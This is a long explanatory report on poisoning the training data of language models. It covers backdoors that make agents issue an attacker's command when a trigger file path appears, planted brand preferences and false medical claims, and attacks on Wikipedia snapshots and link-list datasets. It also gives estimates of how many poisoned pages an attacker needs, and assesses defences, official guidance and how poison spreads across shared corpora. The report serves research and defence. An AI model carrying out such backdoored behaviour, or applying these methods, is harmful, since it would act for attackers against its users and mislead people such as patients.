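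The largest agents issued the attacker's command in 50.9% of attempts when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name. On 92.7% of test prompts, the more widely quoted figure, an agent did so at least once in 32 attempts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, these figures were 1.8% and 10.5%. Larger models were more vulnerable to both triggers. Post-training raised the file-path backdoor's success rate from 3.8% of attempts to about half, because the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive tasks.

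This attack took far more than 250 documents. The 0.1% rate corresponds to roughly half a million, and all five runs with 250 documents failed. In a run with 2,500 documents, a 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. Three runs with 50,000 documents, all with the rare string as the trigger, gave 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data explains that pattern. The team ran each of these tests only once, and their repeated runs at 0.1% also varied widely. The results show that a more complex behaviour can require many more documents, but not how that number grows.

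The study's ordinary trigger matters more for bystanders, because ordinary text could activate the backdoor by accident.

Clean post-training can disable a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning examples and planted a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then switched it off. The same kind of training barely affected the agents' backdoor, which worked on 92.0% of prompts before the training and 91.3% after. Backdoors planted during pretraining may be harder to disable, but the two studies also planted different behaviours, so the comparison can't establish that.

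### Planted preferences fade more

Graf and colleagues tested belief manipulation, which needs no trigger, using text that someone could post as a comment. They chose three pairs of rival companies (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote short questions and answers that always favoured the same company in each pair. For each experiment they used 40 of these texts, repeated until they made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the pretraining tokens. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour.

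They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that share at the 0.1% rate.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
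| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Before fine-tuning, poisoning shifted models of every size about 19 points toward the planted brand. After fine-tuning, the two largest models kept less than 15% of that shift. The 1.3-billion-parameter model then favoured the planted brand 54.0% of the time, against 51.3% for its clean counterpart, a difference few users would notice. Part of that difference may be noise, since there were only 20 test questions for each pair of brands. At the two lower poison rates, the initial shift was smaller, but the same model kept more of it (18% and 21%).

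The results before fine-tuning also suggest that the number of poisoned tokens matters for beliefs. Graf and colleagues gave each model 40 tokens per parameter, so a larger model trained on more poison at the same rate. The smallest model at 0.01% trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. The largest at 0.001% trained on about 520,000 and shifted by 11.2 points. A tenfold change in the rate made little difference when the amounts of poison were similar. But the models also differed in size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of poison.

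These results make belief manipulation look less alarming, at least for preferences between brands. They are much weaker evidence about backdoors, which Graf and colleagues did not plant in these experiments. A planted preference affects how a model answers ordinary questions, and fine-tuning consists largely of such questions with good answers, so clean examples can counteract it. A backdoor stays inactive during the same training because the trigger never appears. That would explain why the gibberish and agent backdoors lasted, though not why the harmful-request backdoor disappeared. Safety training may have countered that one directly by teaching the models to refuse such requests.

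The evidence on beliefs is also unsettled. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that planted beliefs survived in models several times larger, even after preference training. These included product preferences and false facts, such as California being larger than Texas. The two teams used different post-training data, and nobody has tried both post-training recipes on the same poisoned model. Both teams compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, which doesn't show how often a model would produce the false one on its own in conversation.

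The format of the poison may matter too. In the agent experiments, documents that stated a rule in ordinary prose worked on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for sample conversations that demonstrated it. Graf and colleagues planted short exchanges, whereas the state in the vaccine example would publish articles. If the difference applies to beliefs as well, false articles may be more effective than the brand experiments suggest.

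### False medical text

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the vaccine example. The researchers simulated an attack by inserting false medical information into The Pile, a public training corpus. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients who trusted their answers, a more serious harm than a preference for one car maker over another.

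The amount needed probably varies with the subject. In the study's supplementary figures, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent medical terms in The Pile, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. The training data therefore contains a great deal of accurate text to counter a false claim about blood pressure, but may contain hardly any to counter one about an obscure medicine. The storage temperature of a particular vaccine probably gets little coverage too. However, most of the medical terms come from PubMed, a database of medical literature that an outsider can't edit like a wiki.

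### What nobody has tested

The largest published experiment with poison in pretraining appears to be the one that used models with 13 billion parameters. Leading companies train much larger models on much more text, and even Olmo 3 was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, 23 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter models. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors in agents grew stronger with model size, and they expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable. The brand preferences, however, faded faster in larger models. Neither trend has been tested beyond a few billion parameters. It is also unknown how a late training stage on selected text, like Olmo 3's, affects poison.

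Researchers have begun to test complex behaviours, but the agents in those tests learned to issue one fixed command. A harder case is a programming assistant that adds a different, subtle flaw to each piece of software it works on. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could plant behaviour that adapts in this way.

In all these pretraining experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training text, without first passing it through a live website, a crawler, an extraction program and a set of filters. This matters especially for poison that depends on exact wording, such as that in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2025). As Souly and colleagues describe it, *Winter Soldier* used optimisation to make a model learn responses to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data. A filter that searches for those prompts would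 find nothing, but the optimised text might stop working if extraction or rewriting changed it.

The same gap affects the estimate that an attacker would have to target about 190,000 crawled pages. That estimate combines the inclusion probability from Graf and colleagues with the 250-document result, and nobody has tested the two together. The inclusion probability is for readable comments of roughly 50 tokens, whereas the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, many of them random. At that length, 250 comments would contain about 12,500 tokens of poison, compared with 420,000 in the experiment that worked. Longer comments full of random characters might attract moderators' attention or fail the filters, so their inclusion probability could be quite different. However, some pipelines could help the attacker by repeating text that scores well, in which case fewer surviving pages might be enough.

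If the vaccine pages survive filtering as often as ordinary crawled pages, a similar estimate suggests an attacker would need about 2,900 of them to get 250 past FineWeb's filters, 1,600 for C4's and 125,000 for DCLM's. The 300 pages in the example would be too few for any of the three. But the figure of 250 comes from teaching models to produce gibberish, and nobody has established how many articles it takes to teach a model one wrong temperature.

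## Can developers keep poison out or remove it?

Developers can block some of the ways outsiders poison training data, but nobody has shown a reliable way to spot a well-written false page or remove its effect from a finished model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and safeguards, sorts defences into cleaning the data before training, limiting the damage during training, and examining or repairing the model afterwards. Defences used before training tend to take fewer resources, but each protects only one kind of source.

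### Fingerprints for lists of links

The fingerprints that protect lists of links are cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the code. Someone who buys an expired domain can replace the original picture, but the replacement will have a different hash, so a developer who checks the hashes will discard it.

Harmless changes also break the hash match, because a website that resizes, crops or re-compresses a picture produces a different file. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of CC-3M with what its links returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who kept only the matching pictures would lose the other 1.8 million, most of them probably harmless. By comparison, the domains an attacker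 could buy for $1,000 held about 2,600 pictures.

A perceptual hash tolerates small changes because it describes how a picture looks. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's.

A hash also protects only the version the publisher made it from. For LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues had only numerical summaries of the original pictures, since nobody had saved the files. About 183 million of the 408 million pictures had changed by August 2022, nine months after release. LAION has since added hashes, but if it made them from a later download, any picture an attacker had already swapped in would pass the check.

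### Giving volunteers time to correct a snapshot

Against frontrunning, the same researchers proposed two ways to give Wikipedia's volunteers more time to undo a false edit.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place throughout the snapshot to be sure of success. If volunteers take Δ hours to undo a bad edit and the snapshot takes T hours, the share of articles protected is roughly:

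1 − Δ/T

Wikipedia volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to revert a malicious edit, so copying articles for the training data in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them. This estimate assumes that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

Wikipedia could also delay releasing each snapshot and apply any corrections made before release. Volunteers undid about half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would leave about a fifth as many bad edits. Wikipedia should apply only trusted editors' corrections, because otherwise an attacker could use the delay to delete true statements.

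These measures require little except time. They work less well for rarely edited articles and for languages with few volunteers, and neither helps if a false edit looks right to the people checking it. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but the researchers don't report any change to the snapshots. Wikimedia later moved to monthly snapshots, which gives attackers fewer opportunities but is neither of these measures.

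### Filtering text from the open web

Developers can't compare a general web crawl with an original version or wait for editors to correct it, because it has neither. Graf and colleagues suggest three filters against planted comments but tested none of them.

Comment-aware extraction would remove readers' comments, or filter them separately, when a program pulls the text out of a web page. Only 3.4% of pages appear to have a comment system, so little text would be lost, though some of it would be useful discussion. The program would also have to recognise comments on sites that don't use a well-known comment system.

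Source-aware filtering would flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or give them less weight. If 23% of pages with comments allow this, as the larger count suggests, the filter would affect under 1% of crawled pages. An attacker could respond by creating accounts.

The third filter would compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag pages with new comments. Ordinary readers comment too, so it would flag many harmless pages. It would also need an earlier copy of each page, but about a third of the addresses in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive were new to the crawler.

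Website owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how often people can post, or removing repetitive comments. Because 85% of the pages with comments use WordPress, a change to its default settings could have a wide effect. But neither these measures nor the first two filters would stop the state in the vaccine example, because it publishes articles on its own websites. The third filter might flag the state's new pages if it treated every new page as suspicious, but it would then flag a third of the crawl.

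Under a consensus rule, the developer would accept a claim only if it appeared on many unrelated websites. This might stop that state, which would have to control or imitate many of them. But the rule would also remove true statements that few websites make, which could include the correct storage temperature of an uncommon vaccine.

Anomaly detection looks for text that differs statistically from the rest. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of this method on a small set of example answers for fine-tuning, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. The poisoned examples read like ordinary answers on the subject. Most versions of the detectors found none of them, and the best version missed more than half.

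An imperfect filter can still make an attack more expensive. If an attack needs n poisoned documents in the corpus and a filter catches a share r of them, the attacker has to get this many as far as the filter:

n / (1 − r)

If an attack needs 250 documents in the training data, an attacker facing a filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents would have to plant 2,500. The best detector in that test caught less than half, so against it the attacker would need fewer than 500.

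Attackers can also adapt to a filter once they know how it works. *TraceGuard* (2026), a study of poison in collections of pictures and captions, describes the result as an arms race. Its method ranks examples by six measures of suspicion and uses the agreement between the rankings to decide how much to remove. Developers seldom know how much poison there is, so they risk removing too little to stop the attack or throwing away good data.

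### Rewriting the text

Rewriting web pages with a language model is meant to improve their quality, but it can also destroy poison that depends on exact wording.

Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison. For each kind, they took 257 to 310 poisoned documents that had passed the quality filters, split them into paragraphs, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

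| Planted text | Part checked after rewriting | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeat of the question | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful request with a trigger, and a compliant answer | Trigger | 6.7% |
| The same harmful exchange | Harmful answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | Claim | 65.3% |

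Rewriting disabled the harmful-request backdoor by removing the trigger, but most of the harmful answers remained. About two-thirds of the brand claims also remained, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

The triggers in this test were strings such as "cfnm", which a rewriter would probably delete. In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, the more effective trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name. A rewriter might well keep such a path, but nobody appears to have tested this.

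Rewriting also takes a lot of compute, because a model has to process every document. Rewriting a false article about vaccines could make things worse, since the false temperature would appear in cleaner prose.

### Limiting the damage during training

One group of defences is designed to work even when some poison gets in. The developer splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their answers by vote. A poisoned document can then affect only one model. NIST lists this among the "certified" defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee.

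At the scale of a language model, the guarantee would leave each voting model with far less training data. In the worst case, 250 poisoned documents end up in 250 different parts, so the developer needs at least 501 parts for the clean models to have a majority. If the Olmo team had divided its 5.9 trillion tokens this way, each model would have trained on about 12 billion, roughly as much as the smallest models in the 250-document experiment. Voting also works better for models that pick a label than for models that write paragraphs.

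### Searching a trained model for a backdoor

Developers can also look for a backdoor in a finished model without knowing which data caused it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, describes several ways to do this.

One approach is to try to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, software searches for a small pattern that reliably makes the classifier put pictures in the wrong category. This is harder with a language model because it can produce any text, so there is no fixed list of categories to check as there is with a classifier.

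Developers can also train many small models, some clean and some with backdoors, and then train a detector to tell them apart. This may take thousands of models, which is impractical when each one is expensive to train.

NIST warns that researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers with fixed trigger patterns. It also cites a theoretical result that defenders cannot distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary feature of the data without making assumptions about the attack. Language models learn many harmless links between a phrase and a style of answer, such as writing like a lawyer after seeing "hereinafter", and a planted link may look the same inside the model.

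For language models, NIST mentions newer proposals to identify backdoors by studying a model's internals or to detect triggers as users type them. Neither would find belief manipulation, which has no trigger. To find the wrong vaccine temperature, someone would have to ask about that vaccine and know the right answer.

According to the survey of safeguards, defences applied after training need the model's parameters and a small set of clean data. A hospital that uses a company's model over the internet has no access to the parameters, so it cannot apply these defences itself.

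### Retraining and unlearning

The surest way to remove poison is to delete the poisoned documents and retrain the model, but the developer has to find the documents first. Researchers have developed methods, known as poison forensics, for tracing a bad output to the training data behind it, but these help only after someone notices the output. Even finding most of the poison may not be enough. If an attacker planted 500 documents and the developer found half, the remaining 250 would be enough for the gibberish backdoor.

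Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. It is meant to avoid the expense of retraining. Most unlearning methods come from privacy research, where the aim is to remove someone's personal information from a model.

Unlearning methods have worked poorly on poison. *Potion* (2024) reports that Goel and colleagues tested several leading methods on poisoned models that year, and that only one had any success, but it severely damaged the model. Pawelczyk and colleagues later gave unlearning methods an easier task, in which all the data to forget was poison. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the word "unlearning", reports that the methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour, across several kinds of attack and model.

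The second result is more discouraging, because a real developer would rarely have a complete list of the poisoned documents. Correcting an error the model has learned is also somewhat different from deleting the influence of particular documents. A developer can train the model on the right vaccine temperature, but only after discovering that it learned the wrong one.

### What governments advise and require

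In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The paper calls split-view and frontrunning poisoning viable threats. It recommends hashes for lists of links, and a random order or a delay for snapshots. It also advises publishers to download their own lists periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed. It says organisations that use someone else's model should ask for certification that its training data contained no known compromised material, though this would not cover poison nobody has found.

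Some of the agencies' other advice doesn't fit the later evidence. They suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" the poison. In the 250-document experiment, published later that year, much larger amounts of clean text did not prevent a simple backdoor. The agencies also write that abrupt changes in a model's performance are more likely to indicate an attack than gradual ones. That may help with a system that is retrained often, but a backdoor planted in pretraining causes no visible change until someone uses the trigger. The agencies acknowledge that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering, which they call "a best-effort endeavor".

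NIST likewise recommends checking hashes and filtering, and warns that poison in a large corpus may be very difficult to detect. Its most practical suggestion for a user is to treat the model as an untrusted part of a larger system. For example, a hospital could require staff to take storage temperatures from the manufacturer's instructions, whatever the model answers. This works even if nobody finds the poison, though staff lose some of the convenience of asking a model. Hershkovitz similarly advises governments to assume that some poisoning will succeed and to plan for working with unreliable systems.

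The guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act is law. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". This legal category includes certain uses in recruitment and critical infrastructure. An explanatory passage of the Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes the providers of these systems responsible for security. Neither text places a duty on those who publish the datasets.

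The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that July, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). A general chatbot that a pharmacist consults may fall into neither group.

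### Who remains exposed?

A company that cleans its own copy of a web crawl does not change the public archive. The army's contractor could therefore protect itself without making the hospital's supplier any safer.

Developers differ in how much text they have, as well as how much money. DCLM's strict filtering method is public, so a university can use it too, but it discards nearly everything, which is a problem for a developer with little text. Graf and colleagues are particularly concerned about languages with less text online, where an attacker needs fewer pages to dominate a subject. They also point out that attackers can practise against published filters, though such practice gained little in their own test.

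Rewriting a whole corpus, checking facts by hand and retraining depend more on a developer's budget. The NSA and its partners recommend that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data don't use it until better safeguards exist. A small developer that follows this advice will probably build on a larger company's model instead and then depend on that company's checks.

Fixes for datasets distributed as lists of links can spread unevenly. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and all four LAION datasets gained hashes. The researchers report no such change for VGG Face or COYO-700M. They also added a hash check to img2dataset, a free program that accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to their domains, but the check is optional and protects only people who use it.

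Older datasets are harder to fix because their users rely on download programs that nobody maintains centrally. PubFig dates from 2010, and people still downloaded it at least 15 times a month. It has hashes, but only one of the six most popular programs for downloading it could check them, and only if the user ran a separate step. For FaceScrub, one program in six checked hashes automatically.

Corrections also don't reach copies people have already made. The researchers found that people seldom download the largest lists in full and more often use smaller collections drawn from them. Adding hashes to LAION-2B-en does not add them to a collection extracted from it earlier.

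There is little direct evidence on how long faulty copies stay in use after a correction. Olmo 3 was trained on a Wikipedia snapshot that was more than two years old when the model came out, which suggests that the delay can be long.

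## How many models can one poisoned source reach?

A poisoned page in Common Crawl could reach many developers at once, though each keeps a different selection of pages. Common Crawl lists filtered datasets that Google, Meta, Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and datasets) and others have made from its archives. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplied 97% of the documents available for the Dolma 3 dataset and all of those in the DCLM and FineWeb datasets.

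### Who uses Common Crawl?

Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023 were trained on Common Crawl. This is the last full count, and it is three years old.

Newer evidence comes from the training data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only four in January 2026. The EU began enforcing the rule that August. By early December the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had found 80 summaries and listed another 46 models that seemed to need one. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades the summaries but doesn't count how many name Common Crawl.

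Several large developers name Common Crawl as a source of training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl and describes the other public datasets only by type. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl and mentions unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face. The French developer Mistral AI (2026) lists Common Crawl for a small model, Ministral 3 3B, although it tells customers on a help page that it does not disclose its training datasets.

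Other companies don't name the public datasets they use. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes its public datasets as covering sectors such as education, government and law. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists only "publicly available sources from the Internet" under large public datasets. Outsiders can't tell whether either company uses Common Crawl.

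Disclosure by Chinese companies is just as uneven. AIAL gives Tencent and MiniMax a C+ for transparency, the same grade as OpenAI, and DeepSeek a D+. In its model card for V4, DeepSeek refers to publicly available information on the internet. An earlier DeepSeek model for mathematics used data from Common Crawl, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. Chinese groups also publish filtered versions of Common Crawl for others to use. The newsletter AI/TLDR (2026) reports that one such group, OpenBMB, released 1.3 trillion tokens of English text in August, taken from six of Common Crawl's 2025 archives.

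Companies have become less open overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. The two averages are hard to compare because the index had changed its criteria and added companies, but most of the companies it had scored before also did worse.

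Open Future's opinion piece *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) says that all the major providers draw on more or less the same public corpus. This is hard to test because providers disclose so little, but there is at least one partial exception. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens that it processed itself, without open-source training datasets or text generated by language models. Poison in a dataset someone else released could not have entered that pretraining data, but a poisoned web page could have, because the data included public web text.

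A developer can also avoid most of the web. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large collection of openly licensed text. In a comparison with FineWeb's top 1,000 domains, less than 2% of the pages overlapped.

### The same crawl, filtered differently

Two developers who start from the same raw crawl can end up with quite different text. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) measured this by combining public web corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi and searching for near-duplicates. Over 40% of the tokens in the major Arabic corpora were duplicated between sources. After they reduced each group of near-duplicates to a single copy, documents that at least two corpora had kept made up about 30% of the remaining text in Arabic, 33% in Turkish and 36% in Hindi, so most of the distinct text was in only one corpus.

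One Arabic corpus, ArabicWeb24, shared few documents with the others. After the researchers removed duplicates, 93.8% of its documents remained, compared with 53% to 65% for most of the other corpora. They think its makers' filters kept good Common Crawl pages that other pipelines discard. A developer using ArabicWeb24 would therefore avoid much of the poison in the other corpora, but might include poisoned documents that the others had filtered out.

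Overlap can also be lopsided. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, reports that 58% of the Tamil text in C4 also appears in CulturaX, another multilingual web corpus, but only 7% of CulturaX's Tamil text appears in C4. If poisoned pages are as likely to be shared as other text, a poisoned Tamil page in C4 is more likely than not to be in CulturaX too, while one in CulturaX is probably absent from C4.

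Some of this overlap exists because corpora are built from older ones. CulturaX, for example, merges two earlier collections, one of them the multilingual version of C4. A page in both C4 and CulturaX may have passed C4's filters once and then been carried over. Alrashed and Orabona's main proposal is to treat a document as better if several corpora contain it, on the grounds that independent teams have each judged it worth keeping. In their tests, models trained on such documents did slightly better than models trained on the best single corpus. But the corpora aren't fully independent, and their filters don't check facts. A fluent page with the wrong vaccine temperature could get into several corpora, and this method would then rate it as better.

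Developers who use the same filtered release share much more than those who only start from the same crawl. Anything false in the release reaches all of them unless they filter it out. For example, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists three filtered datasets in the training text of the Swiss model Apertus 1.5: FineWeb-2, an educational selection from DCLM, and Nemotron-CC, a version of Common Crawl filtered by the chip company Nvidia. The institute then removed toxic passages, personal information and pages from sites that had opted out of AI training, and it also used quality classifiers. A polite, well-written falsehood could get through all of this. The model's coverage of more than 1,000 languages comes from FineWeb-2 and a filtered version of it, and for many of those languages a developer would struggle to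 find a substitute.

### Building on somebody else's model

A developer's model can be affected by poisoned data that the developer never used. Many companies publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. A model built this way starts with everything the original learned in pretraining, including any errors it learned from poisoned data.

Bielik, a Polish model, is a European example of this. Its makers describe it as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. The Polish team can check its own data, which includes legal and administrative texts, but Mistral keeps the full list of its datasets private.

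Companies in different countries also build on the same base models. The European Open Source AI Index lists Meta's Llama-2-13B as the base model for both LongAlign, by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Starling, by the American start-up Nexusflow. There is no sign that anyone planted a backdoor in the data for Llama 2, but if someone had, both companies would have started with it. Whether an inherited backdoor lasts depends on later training. The file-path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents survived three clean training stages.

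### Training on another model's text

Developers now train models partly on synthetic data, which is data generated by models. OpenAI states that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the data for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 was trained on Common Crawl, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). Something false in Common Crawl could therefore enter GPT-6 Astra's training data both directly and through text that GPT-5.5 wrote.

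The simplest way for poison to pass along this route is as an explicit false statement in the text. A model that has learned the wrong vaccine temperature writes it into a practice question, and the next model learns it from there. The two models don't need to be related. The rewriting test by Graf and colleagues is a small-scale version of this, because most of the false brand claims survived the paraphrasing.

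Poison might also pass through text that doesn't mention it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises. For example, they instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers alone. The student sometimes picked up the obsession, answering with phrases like "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. Cloud and colleagues also found it in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and another team found it in a small Google model.

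Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed only when the teacher and the student had the same base model or closely matched ones. The usual explanation is that the numbers contain faint statistical traces of the teacher, which push a student towards the same trait only if its parameters started out nearly the same as the teacher's. The *Homeopathic Learning* experiment, in which lists of numbers taught a model to answer in German, also used two copies of one model. Hidden transfer is therefore a risk mainly within one company's line of models, or among models built on the same open-weight ancestor. Poisoning is much less likely to spread this way from an American company's model to an unrelated Chinese one.

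*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may not occur in pretraining, which adjusts every parameter. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the results on OpenAI's models harder to explain.

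Most companies that disclose anything about synthetic data say they generate it largely with their own models, which keeps hidden transfer within the same model family. OpenAI also uses third-party models, which it doesn't name. Nobody appears to have traced poison from a public web page into one model and then, through text the first model generates, into another.

### Copies on other websites

Text also spreads when people copy it. A blogger might repeat the false vaccine temperature from the state's website, or paste in a chatbot's answer that contains it. Deduplication removes exact copies and many close ones, but not the same claim in different words.

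The evidence for this route is thin. The best example comes from DeepSeek, which, according to Stanford CRFM, says the web pages it crawled contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Text from an American company's models ended up in a Chinese competitor's training data, apparently without either company arranging it. DeepSeek was describing ordinary answers, not poisoned ones, but its crawler would have collected wrong answers just as easily. Developers can try to block this route by removing AI-generated text from the pages they collect, as Microsoft does. But such text is difficult to recognise, and a false claim that a person has retyped is even harder to catch.

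### Armies, hospitals and rivals

Hershkovitz argues that governments, armed forces and companies increasingly depend on data and models they don't fully control. Military and civilian users also share some suppliers. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which also sell to hospitals and businesses. Because pretraining is so expensive, the military version of a model probably starts from the same pretrained model as the civilian version.

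The overlap extends to rival armies. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta replied that its terms forbade military use, but a few days later it opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors. The two armies' systems may not share every flaw, since Meta has released several generations of Llama. But an attacker who poisoned the training data for one generation could have harmed its own side's models as well as the enemy's.

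Some military systems rely less on shared public data. Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief* quotes Jennifer Swanson, then in charge of the US Army's software purchasing, as saying that any commercial language model learning from the internet "is poisoned today". She used the word loosely, to include ordinary misinformation. She wanted the army to train language models on verified military data inside a secure network. She was more worried about the specialised AI that soldiers would use for battlefield decisions, which learns from the military's own data.

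A poisoned web page would have no direct route into that battlefield AI. It could more easily affect a commercial model that an army uses for office work or supply planning, and a hospital might use the same model. An attacker who poisons the public web may therefore reach civilians more easily than the military systems that matter most.

### Twenty models and one release

Shared data changes the pattern of risk even when it leaves the average unchanged. Suppose there are 20 models, and each has a 10% chance that poison gets into its training data. On average, two of them will be contaminated. If each developer collects its data separately and the chances are independent, the probability that ten or more are contaminated is:

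P(10 or more) = the sum, for k from 10 to 20, of C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20 − k) ≈ 0.000007

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of 20. The probability that ten or more models are contaminated is about seven in a million. If all 20 developers instead use a single release that has a 10% chance of being poisoned, either all the models are contaminated or none are, so the probability of ten or more is 10%, about 14,000 times as high.

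Real developers fall somewhere in between. The middle row of the table assumes four separate releases, each used by five developers.

| Source of the data | Average number contaminated | Chance that none are | Chance that ten or more are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate collections | 2 | 12% | 0.0007% |
| 4 releases, 5 models each | 2 | 66% | 5.2% |
| 1 release for all | 2 | 90% | 10% |

Sharing training data makes both a year with no poisoned models and a year with many much more likely. Splitting the developers among four releases only halves the chance of a large failure, because two poisoned releases are enough to contaminate ten models. Even that reduction requires the releases to be independent, and several of the real ones derive from the same Common Crawl archives.

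The 10% figure is invented, and real developers would not all face the same chance. A society that can repair two faulty models but not ten should prefer the separate collections. An individual hospital has no such reason to prefer them, because its own model has a 10% chance of contamination in every row.

### Exposure and harm

Contaminated training data doesn't always change a model. If each of the 20 models that share a release had an independent 30% chance of learning the false claim once exposed, the chance that ten or more learned it would fall from 10% to about 0.5%. If each model used a separate collection instead, that chance would be about one in 12 billion. Differences in how developers process their data therefore greatly reduce the risk from a shared source, but they do not remove it.

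Those differences are large, as the gap between C4's and DCLM's filters showed, and post-training adds to them. Two models can therefore train on the same false article and give different answers about the vaccine.

However, the 30% chances are unlikely to be independent. Developers copy each other's methods as well as their data, as the Olmo team did with DCLM's filters. If one model learns a falsehood easily, most others may too, for instance because the web contains little accurate text on the subject. Nobody appears to have measured this by giving the same poisoned corpus to several developers and comparing the finished models.

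Whether a wrong answer then harms anyone depends partly on the people who check it. Hershkovitz warns that analysts and AI systems now draw on many of the same sources, including Wikipedia and scientific papers, so both may rely on the same corrupted material. A pharmacist who doubts the model's answer and looks up the vaccine online might find the same page that caused the error.

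## What has happened when public data was contaminated in practice?

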